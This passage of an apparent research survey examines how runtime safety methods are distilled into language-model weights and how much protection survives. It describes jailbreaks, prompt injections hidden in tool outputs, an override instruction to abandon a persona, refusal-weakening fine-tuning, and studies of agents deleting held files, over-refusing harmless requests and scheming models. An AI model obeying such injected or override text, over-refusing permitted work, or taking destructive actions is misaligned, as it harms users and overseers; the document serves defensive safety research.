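On-policy training needs new answers from the student throughout training, while SFT can reuse stored ones. On the earlier assumptions, writing an ordinary answer takes one unit of compute and training on it takes three, so writing an answer once and training on it three times takes about ten units. In on-policy training, the student must write a new answer for each pass and the teacher must read it. Each of these steps takes about one unit if the context is short, so three passes take $3 \times (1 + 1 + 3) = 15$ units.

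The difference in hours can be much larger, because a model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues spent 3.05 hours on ThinkSafe, including writing the data, and 37.2 hours on on-policy self-distillation. The average failure rates were almost the same, at 29.7% and 28.9%. The version of ThinkSafe with full probabilities on harmless prompts took 3.45 hours and had a lower failure rate than either. The on-policy teacher used ThinkSafe's simple instruction, so a stronger teacher might have done better, but it would need to do much better to justify twelve times the hours.

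Thinking Machines found the opposite on competition maths, where on-policy distillation needed 9 to 30 times less compute than SFT to raise a score from 60% to 70%. That comparison relies on extrapolating SFT to about 2 million prompts. Learning to refuse takes far fewer examples, so on-policy training can save less compute there. EOPSA narrows the gap by stopping answers early, which roughly halved generation time.

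On-policy training also requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and both models must split text into tokens the same way. The teacher writes no answers, so a reviewer can't read them and fix or delete bad ones before training begins, as they could with stored answers. A flaw in the instruction affects every correction, and the developer may notice only when the trained student misbehaves.

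The two methods can be used in sequence. Thinking Machines starts with SFT to get the student to produce unfamiliar words, then uses on-policy distillation to refine how it uses them. Wen and colleagues also start with SFT, on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers, to make the teacher less guarded before it corrects the student.

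## How much protection remains when the runtime method is removed

A student can match its teacher closely and still be much less safe, because safety depends on answers that both models rarely give. If a teacher gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 times and its student does so once in 100, the student is a hundred times as likely to help an attacker, even though the two models agree on almost everything.

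### Why a low KL allows a large gap

The total variation distance, which the Qualcomm researchers wanted to minimize, limits how far apart the student's and teacher's rates of unsafe answers can be. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance in terms of the KL divergence:

$$|q(\text{unsafe}) - p(\text{unsafe})| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

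If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the square-root term in the bound is 0.1. A student whose teacher fails once in 10,000 times could therefore fail about 10% of the time and still satisfy the bound.

Pinsker's inequality is loose when failures are this rare. Solving for the highest failure rate that each KL value really permits, with the same teacher, gives lower figures:

| KL (nats) | Pinsker's limit | True maximum, forward KL | True maximum, reverse KL |
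|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 18% | 4.0% |

A student whose KL divergence from its teacher is 0.02 nats can still fail 200 times as often as the teacher if the divergence is forward KL, and 60 times as often if it is reverse KL. Moving 2% of the probability to unsafe answers makes each safe answer 2% less likely, so the forward KL is only $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$ nats.

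These values are for whole answers. KL adds up across tokens, so a student that differs from its teacher by 0.001 nats per token differs by 0.2 nats over a 200-token answer.

These bounds also apply to a single prompt, and even when the average divergence is low, it can be much larger on the prompt an attacker chooses. A forward KL of 2 nats on that prompt would allow a failure rate of 86%.

A low loss can also hide failures within an answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves that two models can have equal loss on stored refusals even if one always recovers after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points in an answer can vary independently. In a real network, all the predictions depend on the same weights, so training on refusals could also improve recovery.

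Fine-tuning may not improve protection much in practice. Researchers tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had learned to give fixed refusals to jailbreaks through distributional adversarial training (DAT). When they sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, more than 99% were word-for-word the same. But when they supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer gave direct refusals. It usually produced loops or irrelevant text, and sometimes it complied.

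### What a runtime check adds

A separate guard model gives the attacker a second defense to defeat. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests unsafely and a guard catches 90% of those answers, so 2% get through. A student trained to imitate this system perfectly would also answer 2% unsafely. Now suppose a jailbreak makes the original model comply with 90% of harmful requests. If the guard still catches 90% of the unsafe answers, 9% get through. The student has no guard, so if the jailbreak undoes its training, it could answer 90% unsafely.

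The guard helps less if a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model also gets it past the guard. But a guard that checks the finished answer can catch harm that was hidden in the request, unless the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer.

Runtime methods also do extra computation on every query. A model with a guideline in its prompt can compare an unfamiliar request with the guideline, and a critic can reread a draft. The student has to reach the same result using only what it learned from the training prompts. Yu and colleagues found with maths that a model can't always learn to do without the extra computation.

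A system prompt provides the extra work but no second component, because the same model reads the prompt and writes the answer.

### The same guideline in the prompt and in the weights

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a safety guideline in a model's prompt with the same guideline trained into the model. The Qwen3 reasoning models it tested wrote the guidelines themselves. Each model started from a small set of harmful and harmless prompts and drafted rules for telling them apart. It tried the rules on 200 more prompts, then revised the rules after seeing up to eight harmful requests it had missed and up to eight harmless ones it had refused. After four rounds, the researchers kept the version that had scored highest on a separate set of prompts.

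They trained the guideline into the model by context distillation, using SFT on 200 examples each of harmful and harmless requests. A rule-based filter kept only responses that refused the harmful requests or answered the harmless ones.

They tested the models on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. The average in the table is the mean of the two rows above it:

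| | Original | Guideline in prompt | After SFT, no guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Safe on harmful requests | 48.6% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Didn't refuse harmless requests | 96.7% | 96.2% | 83.3% |
| Average | 72.6% | 96.0% | 86.7% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | |
| Safe on harmful requests | 52.4% | 92.4% | 94.3% |
| Didn't refuse harmless requests | 96.2% | 96.2% | 80.9% |
| Average | 74.3% | 94.3% | 87.6% |

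Training kept about 60% of the points that the guideline added to the smaller model's average (14.1 of 23.4) and about 67% of those it added to the larger model's (13.3 of 20.0).

The students got worse mainly at recognizing harmless requests. The 14B student was slightly safer on harmful requests than the same model with the guideline in its prompt, but it refused 19% of harmless ones, compared with 4% for the prompted model. One harmless prompt was a request for a farewell scene in a fantasy story, with emphasis on the characters' consent. The 8B student's reasoning mentioned the consent and included a decision to write the scene, but the model then refused.

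With the largest training sets, the students responded safely to 98 to 99% of harmful requests, but over-refusal rose sharply. A further round of DPO on the students' own mistakes made each model about one percentage point less likely to refuse a harmless request and made the smaller model slightly less safe.

An AI judge assigned most of these scores. When people checked the students' answers, their scores differed from the judge's by about 7 percentage points on average. That difference is nearly as large as the gaps of 7 to 9 points between the students and the prompted models, so the exact share of the gain that remained is uncertain.

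The students did worse against attackers who adapted. Wang and colleagues ran two attacks that evolve a prompt against a particular model, using about 12 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 28 to 58% of the time, even against the more resistant of the SFT and DPO versions in each case. A real attacker could make far more queries. OPSA, the on-policy method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also remained vulnerable to an attacker that revises its prompts.

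Scores on fixed prompts predicted these results poorly. On WildJailbreak, the SFT and DPO versions of the 14B model were equally safe on harmful requests. But one attack succeeded 28% of the time against the SFT version and 51% against the DPO version, close to the 54% for the original model. The researchers didn't run these attacks against the model with the guideline in its prompt, so it may be just as vulnerable.

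### A narrow failure with no attacker

Training can work as well as a runtime check, or better, when the failure is narrow and nobody is trying to cause it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small models that decide whether to carry out requests on a user's device, such as deleting a file. After a model correctly deleted a file that was no longer on legal hold, it became more likely to delete the next file even though that one was still on hold. In the worst-affected model, the share of sessions without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%.

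The researchers tried several runtime fixes. One had the same model judge each deletion again in a fresh context, without its earlier decisions. This worked for six of seven models, but it required an extra model call for every deletion and made the models ask the user for permission more often. Telling the model to check each file's status worked in only one of two tests.

They also trained eleven models to imitate one that rarely made the mistake. On new sessions of the same kinds of task, every student avoided violations at least 99.9% of the time after the precedent, with no extra calls. On two kinds of task absent from the training data, the fix worked in most students but failed in two. This experiment shows that training can replace a runtime check. Because the teacher had no runtime method, it doesn't show how much of such a check's effect a student can learn.

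The choice of teacher mattered a great deal. When Tian and colleagues used a teacher that often made the mistake, three students avoided violations only 37 to 39% of the time, compared with 73 to 82% before training. Their filter checks only the format of the teacher's replies, so it lets such mistakes through, unlike the filter Pathmanathan and Huang used. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) also warns that small flaws in a teacher's safety can become notable failures in a student.

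### Personas that survive an instruction to drop them

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found that a trained persona resists override instructions better than one set by a system prompt. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The model being trained answered the same questions without the statements. The researchers then used DPO to raise its probability of giving the in-character answers relative to its own.

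In a second stage, called introspection, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as biographies of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on this text reinforced the student's persona and added details that weren't in the original statements.

To test the personas, the researchers added one of eight override instructions to each of 500 ordinary prompts. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the answer. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona well on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The fully trained models kept their personas best on average.

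A second test began with an ordinary answer from the original model. The trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Both rows are trained models, so this test shows the value of the second stage but doesn't compare training with prompting.

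The override test also favors training somewhat. When an instruction asks for the model's real identity, a prompted model obeys by dropping the persona, while a trained model can obey by keeping it, because the persona is now its default behavior. The test measures style, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether a caring persona makes a model harder to talk into helping with a crime.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a prompt easily produced the same cautious character in every model tested, but the character was much easier to distill into Gemma models than into Qwen models.

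### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to ignore such instructions. A frozen copy of the model invented tasks and completed them using tools, then wrote malicious instructions to insert into the tools' outputs. The model being trained read the outputs with the malicious instructions and learned to match the probabilities that the frozen copy had given each token without those instructions present.

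An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because some are legitimate, such as an email that explains how to confirm a password change. The researchers therefore made many of the tasks depend on such instructions.

They compared the trained model with three runtime defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. "Tasks done" is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed while under attack:

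| Defense | Gemma-4-12B: attacks that worked | Gemma-4-12B: tasks done | Qwen3.8-27B: attacks that worked | Qwen3.8-27B: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 64.0% | 5.8% | 80.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | 34.1% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 82.6% |
| Mark the untrusted text | 43.9% | 55.8% | 0.9% | 85.4% |
| Scan the text with a separate detector | 16.1% | 42.9% | 2.7% | 58.6% |
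| RAISED | 1.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% | 84.1% |

On Gemma, no runtime defense worked nearly as well as RAISED. The detector blocked more than half of the successful attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. On Qwen, which was more resistant from the start, marking the untrusted text worked as well as training.

With the same data, the SFT objective made Gemma about as hard to attack as self-distillation did, but it also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a test with longer and more open-ended tasks, the original model completed 61.7% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 17.5% after SFT and 55.5% after self-distillation. On harmless questions, the self-distilled model's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.001 nats per token.

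All the attacks in the table were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an attack that learns from the defended model's responses, but in most cases it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have made progress. They also note that the student inherits its teacher's mistakes on clean text.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same idea against jailbreaks. The teacher receives a plain harmful request, which it refuses by default, and the student receives a disguised version of the same request.

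In each round of training, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack the current student, add the prompts that work to the training data, and train the student to match a frozen copy that sees the plain request. After five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B, at least one of their attacks worked on 14% of harmful requests, compared with 44% for DAT and 100% for the original model. The test used different requests but the same types of attack as training, so a new type might succeed more often.

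This protection came with a large increase in over-refusal. The original model fully answered 84% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with only 31% for the trained model. When asked how to stop a Python program, the trained model called the request inappropriate before giving the commands.

### Why prompting does better in some tests and training in others

These results are compatible because the tests involve different threats. Later text can contradict a system prompt, as the override instructions in *Open Character Training* do, and a hidden instruction contradicts the user's request in the same way. Behavior trained into the weights doesn't depend on a sentence that an attacker can tell the model to ignore. The WildJailbreak requests mostly disguise what they ask for, and a written guideline helps the model recognize it.

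The length of the conversation matters too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a system prompt defended well against four jailbreaks in short exchanges, about as well as changing the model's internal activations did. But it cites evidence that models attend less to a system prompt as a conversation grows. Wang and colleagues tested their guideline on single requests, which may have given it an advantage, and a trained model might match it over a long conversation.

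The teachers also had different information. A developer could leave the guideline in the prompt, so a student trained to imitate its effect had little room to do better. In RAISED, the teacher saw the document without the malicious instruction, which the researchers could remove because they had inserted it themselves. In deployment, nobody knows in advance which sentence to remove. A student trained on this teacher's outputs can therefore be safer than any runtime method available to the developer.

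None of these studies ran an adaptive attack on both a runtime method and the student trained to replace it. That test would measure the lost protection most directly, and a developer can run it by giving the same attacker the same number of attempts against each version. The test matters most when the runtime method includes a separate guard, because switching to the student alone removes that guard entirely.

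### Whether the protection survives further training

Companies and users often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, for instance to improve its maths. This can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. Fine-tuning the main model can change anything in its weights, but it doesn't change a separate guard.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether distilled safety survives this. Their main teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting harmful web pages and adding refusals and educational articles. The student was a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. The researchers measured the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on grade-school maths:

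| Model | Before maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| On-policy student of a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Off-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| On-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| The safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Before the maths training, all five models looked safe, and the two students of the safety-pretrained teacher were nearly identical. Afterwards, attacks succeeded three times as often against the off-policy student as against the other. A safety test run immediately after distillation would not have shown this difference.

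On-policy training alone wasn't enough, since the on-policy student of an ordinary teacher did no better than a model with no distillation. The off-policy version used forward KL while the on-policy version used reverse KL, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training on the student's own text.

The advantage was smaller when the student came from another model family. After maths training, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against a distilled Llama-3-8B and 16.7% against one with ordinary safety training. The advantage also shrank and then disappeared as the share of unsafe examples in the fine-tuning data rose. At 10%, the distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time and the ordinary model 57.4%. At 20%, the two were about equally unsafe, while the teacher gave harmful answers only 23.2% of the time.

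SafeLM's safety came from pretraining, so Shang and colleagues didn't test distilling a runtime method. A teacher that relies on a prompt or a guard has usually had ordinary safety training, like the teacher in the second row, so that row's result gives some reason to expect behavior distilled from a runtime method to be fragile too.

With activation steering, it is possible to study durability without any imitation error. If $d$ is a unit vector for some behavior inside the network, a developer can remove that component at runtime or change the weight matrices once:

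$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

The operation is linear, so both approaches give the same result, and the second adds no computation when the model answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) used edits of this kind to weaken or remove refusals in five models. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on general instruction data, in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect, but one model returned fully to its original refusal rate and another kept 56% of the effect.

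Reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 7%. The data and settings both differed, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens edits less. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect after the supervised training. Few of the supervised examples worked against short answers.

Fine-tuning restored refusals but reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights in every run, so the models must have learned another way to refuse. A developer who checked only that the edit was still there would not have noticed that refusals had returned.

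In this experiment, the safe behavior returned. Fine-tuning might also wear away an edit that adds safety, but Glass and colleagues didn't test one. They recommend retesting a model's behavior after any further training. When runtime steering is still possible, they prefer it to editing the weights because the developer can recalculate the steering vector for the fine-tuned model.

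## Side effects of training data that looks aligned

In the usual recipe, a filter judges the teacher's outputs one at a time. It can remove an answer that helps with a burglary, but it doesn't test what the student will learn from the remaining answers together. Training changes weights that the student also uses for requests unlike any in the data, so the student can become less safe even if every example is harmless.

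### Refusals copied from a safer model

In December 2025, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reported that students became easier to jailbreak after copying a safe teacher. The researchers gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and used SFT to train three smaller models on its answers. They then tested the students on 315 harmful requests in ten languages, only four of which appeared in the training data. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer:

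| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up across training runs with different random seeds, but Llama's could easily be due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA produced an almost equally bad result (19.8%).

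The last column points to a likely cause. About 57% of o1-mini's answers were simple refusals, and another 33% were "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive topic carefully or steer an unsafe role-play somewhere safer. o1-mini can reason about how far to go, but the student is trained only on the finished answer, so it may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning where to stop.

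Removing the boundary answers made two student models safer than they were before training and more than halved the increase in unsafe behaviour for Gemma. Removing them also shrank the dataset by at least a third, so part of the improvement could come from training on less data. All three students lost 5 to 8 points on grade-school maths, and they had similar losses when trained on the filtered data.

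Qwen appeared to become less safe partly because its Swahili improved. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were nonsensical or irrelevant, and the researchers didn't count those as unsafe. As training made more of the answers coherent, the share counted as unsafe rose.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, using the same test, prompts from the same collection and two of the same students. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student. It receives each harmful request in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language. The student receives only the target-language request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's probabilities differ. The method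 uses the model's existing English safety training, so nobody has to write or translate answers.

Qin and colleagues also counted nonsensical answers as failures. With on-policy training, Llama's failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0% and Qwen's from 21.7% to 10.0%. In Swahili, which the training data didn't include, Llama's rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, whereas SFT on safe answers from GPT-4o lowered it to 17.7%.

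That SFT also cut Llama's failure rate, to 8.5%, so copying refusals doesn't always make a model less safe. The two studies used different teachers and counted nonsense differently, so it's hard to say why their results conflict. One of Qin and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the source of the refusal matters. When they gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction, Llama's failure rate fell only to 11.6%, and its knowledge score dropped to 18.6%. Their method needs a model that is already safe in at least one language, and their tests of knowledge and maths didn't measure whether the students refuse more harmless requests.

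### Harmless data and the chat template

Like fine-tuning on maths, distillation on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones that had already had safety training, using Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 everyday instructions. Half of the loss came from SFT on the dataset's answers and half from the forward KL divergence between teacher and student.

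The researchers varied the chat template, the special markers that tell a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. Some students trained with the markers and others on the same text without them. The researchers then tested every student with the markers, as a deployed chat model would normally run. These are the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests:

| Student | Test | Before | Trained without template | Trained with template |
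|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Training with the template was worse in every case. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals become tied to the template during safety training, and that thousands of harmless exchanges in the same format then overwrite the connection. They compared the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts before and after training. With the template, the cosine similarity between the two was between 0.53 and 0.75, where 1 means no change. Without the template, it was at least 0.97. But the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama more than doubled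 even without the template, so preserving this direction doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when both teacher and student used the template, but 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The researchers conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but these figures suggest that using the template for both models matters most. A developer distilling a chat model would normally do so.

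Leaving the template out of training isn't a complete fix. Students trained without it improved less at following instructions, and an attacker who downloads the model can also run it without the template. In tests without the template, the original Qwen model complied with 44.9% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 54.1% for the student trained with the template and 57.7% for the one trained without it.

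Developers who distill safe behavior often add harmless requests to the training data to prevent over-refusal. These results give them a reason to check how that part of the data affects refusals. Self-distillation may do less damage because the student trains on text closer to its own output.

### Good behavior carried into the wrong setting

A student can also learn a behavior that is right in the training examples and apply it where it is wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in three domains in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training questions with appropriate answers and 1,000 test questions for which the same behavior would be inappropriate.

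In one domain, the training examples select farm animals by sex, and the test questions concern fairness between men and women. In another, the examples encourage researchers to keep and share their data, and the test questions involve private information such as the user data of a mobile app. The third pairs factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, with questions about human safety. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and had another model judge the answers:

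| Test questions | Misaligned answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly confined to the matching domain. On three general tests, the trained models gave misaligned answers at most 6.2% of the time, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

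Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similarities in how the models represent the questions. A question about choosing a ram and one about choosing an employee can have the same structure, and fine-tuning then shifts the model's representations of both in the same direction. To test this, they altered the training questions' representations during fine-tuning to make them less like those of the test questions. This reduced misaligned answers in most settings, although the models still learned the training data. Rewording the test questions only partly reduced misaligned answers, so shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the effect.

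General safety data didn't reliably help. In the privacy experiment, the misalignment rate stayed high even with 4,000 safety examples, four times the size of the training set. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to about its original level. Putting good examples in the prompt also worked well. Both remedies require the developer to know which domain is at risk.

The researchers built their test questions to mirror the training questions, so the results show that context confusion can happen but not how common it is. They also found a milder case in Dolly, an existing dataset with 391 questions that ask the model to choose among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these questions did worse than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples when asked which group of job applicants to avoid. Over-refusal may have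 a similar cause, since the student applies a refusal that was right for one request to another that only resembles it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to it. For example, they gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the model on them, without the system prompt. When they asked this student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's favorite.

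The procedure is ordinary context distillation, except that the training prompts are unrelated to the instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with wolves, and the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait by moving a short distance to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's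 weights by $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The overlap is positive whenever the teacher's change affects its outputs on the training prompts at all. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a small enough step with positive overlap moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

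In a toy example, a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Their sum determines the numbers it writes, and the second weight alone determines how strongly it favors owls. The teacher's weights are (0, 1), so its number output is 1. Training the student on that output raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has half the teacher's preference for owls. If the numbers depended on two other weights instead, the same training would not change the student's preference.

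The theorem covers only the first training step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the student will keep moving towards the teacher over a whole training run. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on image classifiers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the setup, in which the student never sees a handwritten digit or a label. It is trained only to match extra teacher outputs that have no assigned meaning, yet it still learns something about recognizing digits.

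In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's activations in a fairly consistent direction, much as activation steering would, and that training a student on numbers the prompted teacher writes gives it a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. Steering couldn't make the original model favor four of the 16 animals they tried, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Steering directions worked less reliably on another model's numbers, which would explain why traits rarely pass between different models this way.

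Nief and colleagues are more sceptical. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt. In the wolf experiment, removing the default prompt at test time lowered the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) both report transfer with all weights trained, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA, though it may be fragile.

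Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting point. They trained many small models on number sequences and compared each with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favored the target animal more than any control did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median rise was 0.8 points. A shared starting point therefore isn't strictly necessary when the student trains on sampled text, but it makes the transfer of a preference far more common and much stronger.

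A shared base model matters much less in on-policy distillation, where the student is also trained on the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The student's own text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered every word in the vocabulary, including "bear". Leaving animal names out when comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's sharply reduced the transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, but with on-policy training Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred texts used repeatedly.

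Self-distillation meets the shared-start condition by definition. But the student already has the original model's flaws, so this channel can add only what the runtime method contributes. A safety instruction, for example, might make the student more cautious than the training examples are, which could improve refusals or add to over-refusal. The danger is greater if the teacher has had training that the student hasn't, because the student could then pick up a new flaw.

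### Unsafe habits in filtered records

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this with a readiness to delete things, which matters more than a favorite animal. They instilled the habit in a Llama-3.1-8B agent by training it on 150 tasks that called for deletion. The agent then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as "purge" and "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

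The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either destroy something or choose a milder action. It chose destruction first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

Part of this was unrelated to deletion, because the student also learned from the teacher to write short plans that went straight to a single action. To measure this part, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of destructive ones, and its student chose destruction 6.9% of the time. In another version, agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these sessions, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

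A stricter filter didn't help. A second language model read the 1,200 plans from three runs and removed only one, and the average rate of destructive choices afterwards was 41.8%. The original filter may have helped pass on the bias, because it removed 39 to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', which left the biased student with an unusual selection of tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also picked up the habit, even though the filter kept most of the plans in their case.

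The effect was weaker in a Qwen student, which rose from 16.2% before training to 25.5% after. The Llama students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, because reading the training data wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Leaving unwanted traits behind

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by Ryan Greenblatt, analyzes how a developer might also use distillation to copy a model's skills without its bad traits. Suppose reinforcement learning has made a model very capable but also taught it to cheat on tasks. The developer worries that the model has begun to scheme, meaning it hides harmful aims while appearing to cooperate. Removing the cheating from the original training may have been impractical because many examples that taught useful skills also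 involved some cheating.

Once the capable model exists, the developer can have it generate examples of any task. They can choose tasks on which it behaves well, filter out any remaining cheating, and train a weaker but trustworthy model on the remaining examples. The new model might gain the skills without the training that led the first one to scheme. Copying skills from reinforcement learning back into the original base model takes far less computation than the reinforcement learning did, so the developer could try this repeatedly.

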